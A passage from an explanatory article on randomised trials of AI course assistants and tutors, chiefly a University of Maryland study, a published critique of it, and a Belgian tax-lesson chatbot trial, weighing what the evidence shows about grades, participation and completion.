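The largest category combines instrumental and executive requests, and Liu and colleagues say the categories are not direct evidence of cognitive offloading. The last row, which is easier to interpret, shows that only about 24 requests in the whole term asked for feedback on a student's own attempt. That kind of help most clearly leaves the work to the student.

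The trial can't show whether tutoring mode works better than direct answers, because only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term, and they had chosen it themselves. Liu and colleagues say their findings apply to the assistant as instructors set it up, not to tutors that offer more guidance.

### Displacement without copying

The researchers suspect that the assistant displaced other ways of studying. A student who can ask a chatbot has less reason to open the lecture slides, read a discussion or write to her instructor. Students who used the assistant were more likely than others in the same courses to report asking instructors fewer questions about course content and sending fewer messages. But users may have differed from non-users in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the assistant caused the difference.

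Displacement can limit what a student learns even when she doesn't copy an answer. Suppose the accounting student asks the chatbot about debits and understands its explanation. If she had gone to the slides, she might also have seen the next topic, and if she had asked her instructor, the instructor might have noticed that she was confused about credits too. Withholding answers wouldn't prevent this loss, because a student can still go to the chatbot for hints instead of going to office hours.

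The course assistant was meant to handle some of the questions students would otherwise ask instructors. In its recruitment notice for instructors, *AI Pilot Research Study*, the University of Maryland promised fewer repetitive questions in office hours. An instructor loses little if students stop asking her for the quiz date, but if they also stop asking why their method fails, she has less chance to find out what they haven't understood.

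But displacement by the assistant itself can't easily explain a fall this large, because so few students used it. If it had lowered only its users' grades, and 15% of students in the matched sections used it, each user would have had to lose an average of

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD.

A loss of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, which is not believable. Use may have been higher in the matched sections, but these figures would be plausible only if it was several times higher.

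The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a notice to its staff, reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. These students probably weren't weaker to begin with, since students with better high school grades generally used the assistant less. If the effect is real, most of it must have come from something other than conversations with the assistant.

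Seeing a university chatbot on the course page might have persuaded some students that AI was acceptable and led them to use ChatGPT, in which case the harm would come from over-reliance on another chatbot. Instructors might also have changed their teaching. For instance, if they set fewer online discussions because they expected students to ask the assistant, students would have participated less because they had fewer opportunities.

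### Thirty instructors and their grading

Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors, not 2,379 students. Some instructors mark more strictly than others. If instructors' average grades had an SD of 0.4 on the same scale as the results, then with 15 instructors in each group, a gap of 0.29 SD or more would appear by chance in about one trial in twenty. Comparing instructors of the same course should reduce this variation, but the matched subsample contains fewer instructors.

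Luck could produce an even larger gap in participation. One instructor might set a quiz every week while another teaching the same course sets two all term, so their students' records would look very different even if both groups worked equally hard. Measuring the share of available activities each student completed would solve much of this problem.

The matched subsample gives the fairer comparison, because an English course and a sociology course may differ in many ways. The effect on grades was also larger and clearer in this subsample. A real effect could well be easier to see in a fairer comparison, but estimates from a smaller sample also vary more by chance. The October abstract gives only the larger figure for grades, while the apparently later version also includes the weaker result for all courses.

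Final grades are also a poor substitute for an unassisted test. Instructors set the grades knowing whether their course had the assistant, and one who worried about AI might have written harder exams or marked homework more suspiciously. Many courses give credit for quizzes and discussion posts, so a student who skipped them could get a lower grade without having learned less. A common exam, marked by people who didn't know which sections had the assistant, would be much better evidence.

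Page views are harder still to interpret. A student who asks the assistant for a deadline instead of clicking through four pages saves time without missing anything. Another might download all the slides in the first week and study them every night, but the website would record only one active day. The number of views also depends on whether the instructor puts the reading list on one page or ten. The fall in participation in quizzes and assignments is more worrying, because a chatbot's answer can't replace doing them.

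### Bartanen's critique

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education researcher Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or even wrong. He praises the researchers for running a randomised trial in real courses, but thinks the abstract leaves out their most important finding, that hardly anyone used the assistant. With so little use, he would have expected no effect. He considers the large negative effects implausible enough that a reader could reasonably dismiss them.

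Bartanen also objects to calling the intervention tutoring, because most instructors left the assistant in direct-instruction mode and students mostly asked it one-off questions. He accepts that access could affect students who never used the assistant, but only if it affected their grades in some other way.

He is right that the trial doesn't show what happens when students talk to an AI tutor. But low use doesn't rule out an effect of access, because an announcement reaches every student even if few of them follow the link. The size of the effect is the bigger problem. A link most students ignored seems unlikely to have reduced participation by almost a full standard deviation, and differences between instructors are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

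Liu and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to Bartanen's criticism, but what appears to be the later version of their paper is more cautious. Its title refers to "access to" a tutor, and its abstract says that a tutor may "reduce" engagement with other activities, where the October abstract had "displace". These changes bring the claims closer to what the trial tested, whether or not the criticism prompted them.

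Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's authors, had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all students. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she told Inside Higher Ed (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The wider launch is on hold. The university now advises instructors who use the assistant to treat it as a supplement to course materials, problem-solving and office hours.

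### Other trials of optional tutors

Other trials give little evidence that AI tutors necessarily displace useful study. Fischer and colleagues found that their Berlin students scored 0.23 SD higher with an AI tutor, averaged across both kinds of access, and that the tutor did not displace reading. But those students had nothing else to do for 25 minutes. A Maryland student could use the time she saved to study another subject or stop studying.

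*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* is a closer comparison. It tested a tutor that also drew on course materials in an introductory university marketing course. Students with the tutor did not differ significantly from the control group in performance, confidence or interest in the course. Students in Tennessee also rarely used their tutor, Khanmigo, but Oreopoulos and Low found a small gain in their mathematics scores.

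### A chatbot tailored to Belgian tax lessons

A Belgian trial found that matching a chatbot to the curriculum can make students more likely to finish their work. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, studied 2,440 secondary students in 58 schools in Flanders, mostly aged 16 to 18, as they learned about income tax. Within each class, they randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the lesson:

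- the existing course materials, with no chatbot;
- a shortened lesson with a generic chatbot that knew the principles of taxation but not the details of Belgian tax law;
- a chatbot built for the Flemish curriculum and Belgian tax law, which adapted to students' answers and gave them personal feedback.

The researchers counted students as completing the module if they took the test at the end. The differences below are adjusted for students' backgrounds and schools.

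| Version | Completed the module | Difference from existing materials | Effect on test gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing materials | 23.8% | – | – |
| Generic chatbot | 19.3% | −5.0 points | −0.002 SD |
| Tailored chatbot | 33.5% | +9.7 points | +0.036 SD |

One passage of the paper swaps the first two completion rates, but the order here is the only one that fits the researchers' estimates.

The tailored chatbot also seems to have kept more of the weaker students. In the generic group, students who finished had scored clearly higher on the first test than those who dropped out. The gap in the tailored group was less than half as large. The generic chatbot's effect on completion was worse in technical and vocational programmes.

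The evidence on learning is much weaker, because about three-quarters of the students never took the final test. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte assumed that everyone who dropped out had learned nothing. They call this assumption conservative, but it favours whichever group has the most finishers. A student who read the ordinary materials but skipped the test may have learned plenty, and would still be counted as having learned nothing. When they instead assigned every dropout the typical gain of those who finished, the estimated benefit fell to 0.008 SD.

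Their abstract also reports a gain of 0.36 SD two months later among students who finished because they had the tailored chatbot. That figure comes from the 141 students who took the follow-up test, 6% of those who began the trial. Across all students, the researchers found no clear lasting effect.

Even the size of the effect on completion depends on the analysis. The trial's registry entry, *The Tailoring Premium* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025), reports a 13.2-point advantage in completion for the tailored chatbot and an effect on immediate learning of 0.126 SD, the latter more than three times the figure in the paper. In both, more students finished with the tailored chatbot than with ordinary materials.

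### Why the two trials differ

Both the Maryland assistant and the tailored Belgian chatbot drew on the course, so that can't explain why the Maryland assistant seemed to reduce participation while the Belgian chatbot seemed to increase completion. The Belgian chatbot also adapted to students' answers and gave feedback, while the Maryland assistant mostly just answered questions when asked. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the Belgian content from that of the feedback. The feedback may have mattered more, since many test questions were general calculations that gave students the figures they needed.

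The chatbots were also used differently in each course. Students in Flanders did their assigned work by going through a lesson with the chatbot. At Maryland, the chatbot was an extra link alongside the assigned work, and a student who used it might do less of the other coursework. Goblins in Arizona was closer to the Flanders chatbot, because teachers assigned the problems that students solved with it.

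However, the contrast may be due as much to differences between the trials as to the chatbots. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte compared students in the same classes, so a strict teacher or a badly organised website would have affected all three groups. At Maryland, differences in teachers or websites could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. The outcomes also differed, as one trial measured whether students finished a short module and the other whether they kept up with a course for a whole term.

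Maryland could find out more by repeating the trial with three groups of sections. One group would have the assistant as an optional link, as before. Another would do a weekly exercise with the assistant in tutoring mode, and the third would do the same exercise without it. If each instructor taught two sections in different groups and all sections took the same exam, differences in grading would matter much less. Comparing the two groups that did the exercise would show whether the tutor added anything to it.
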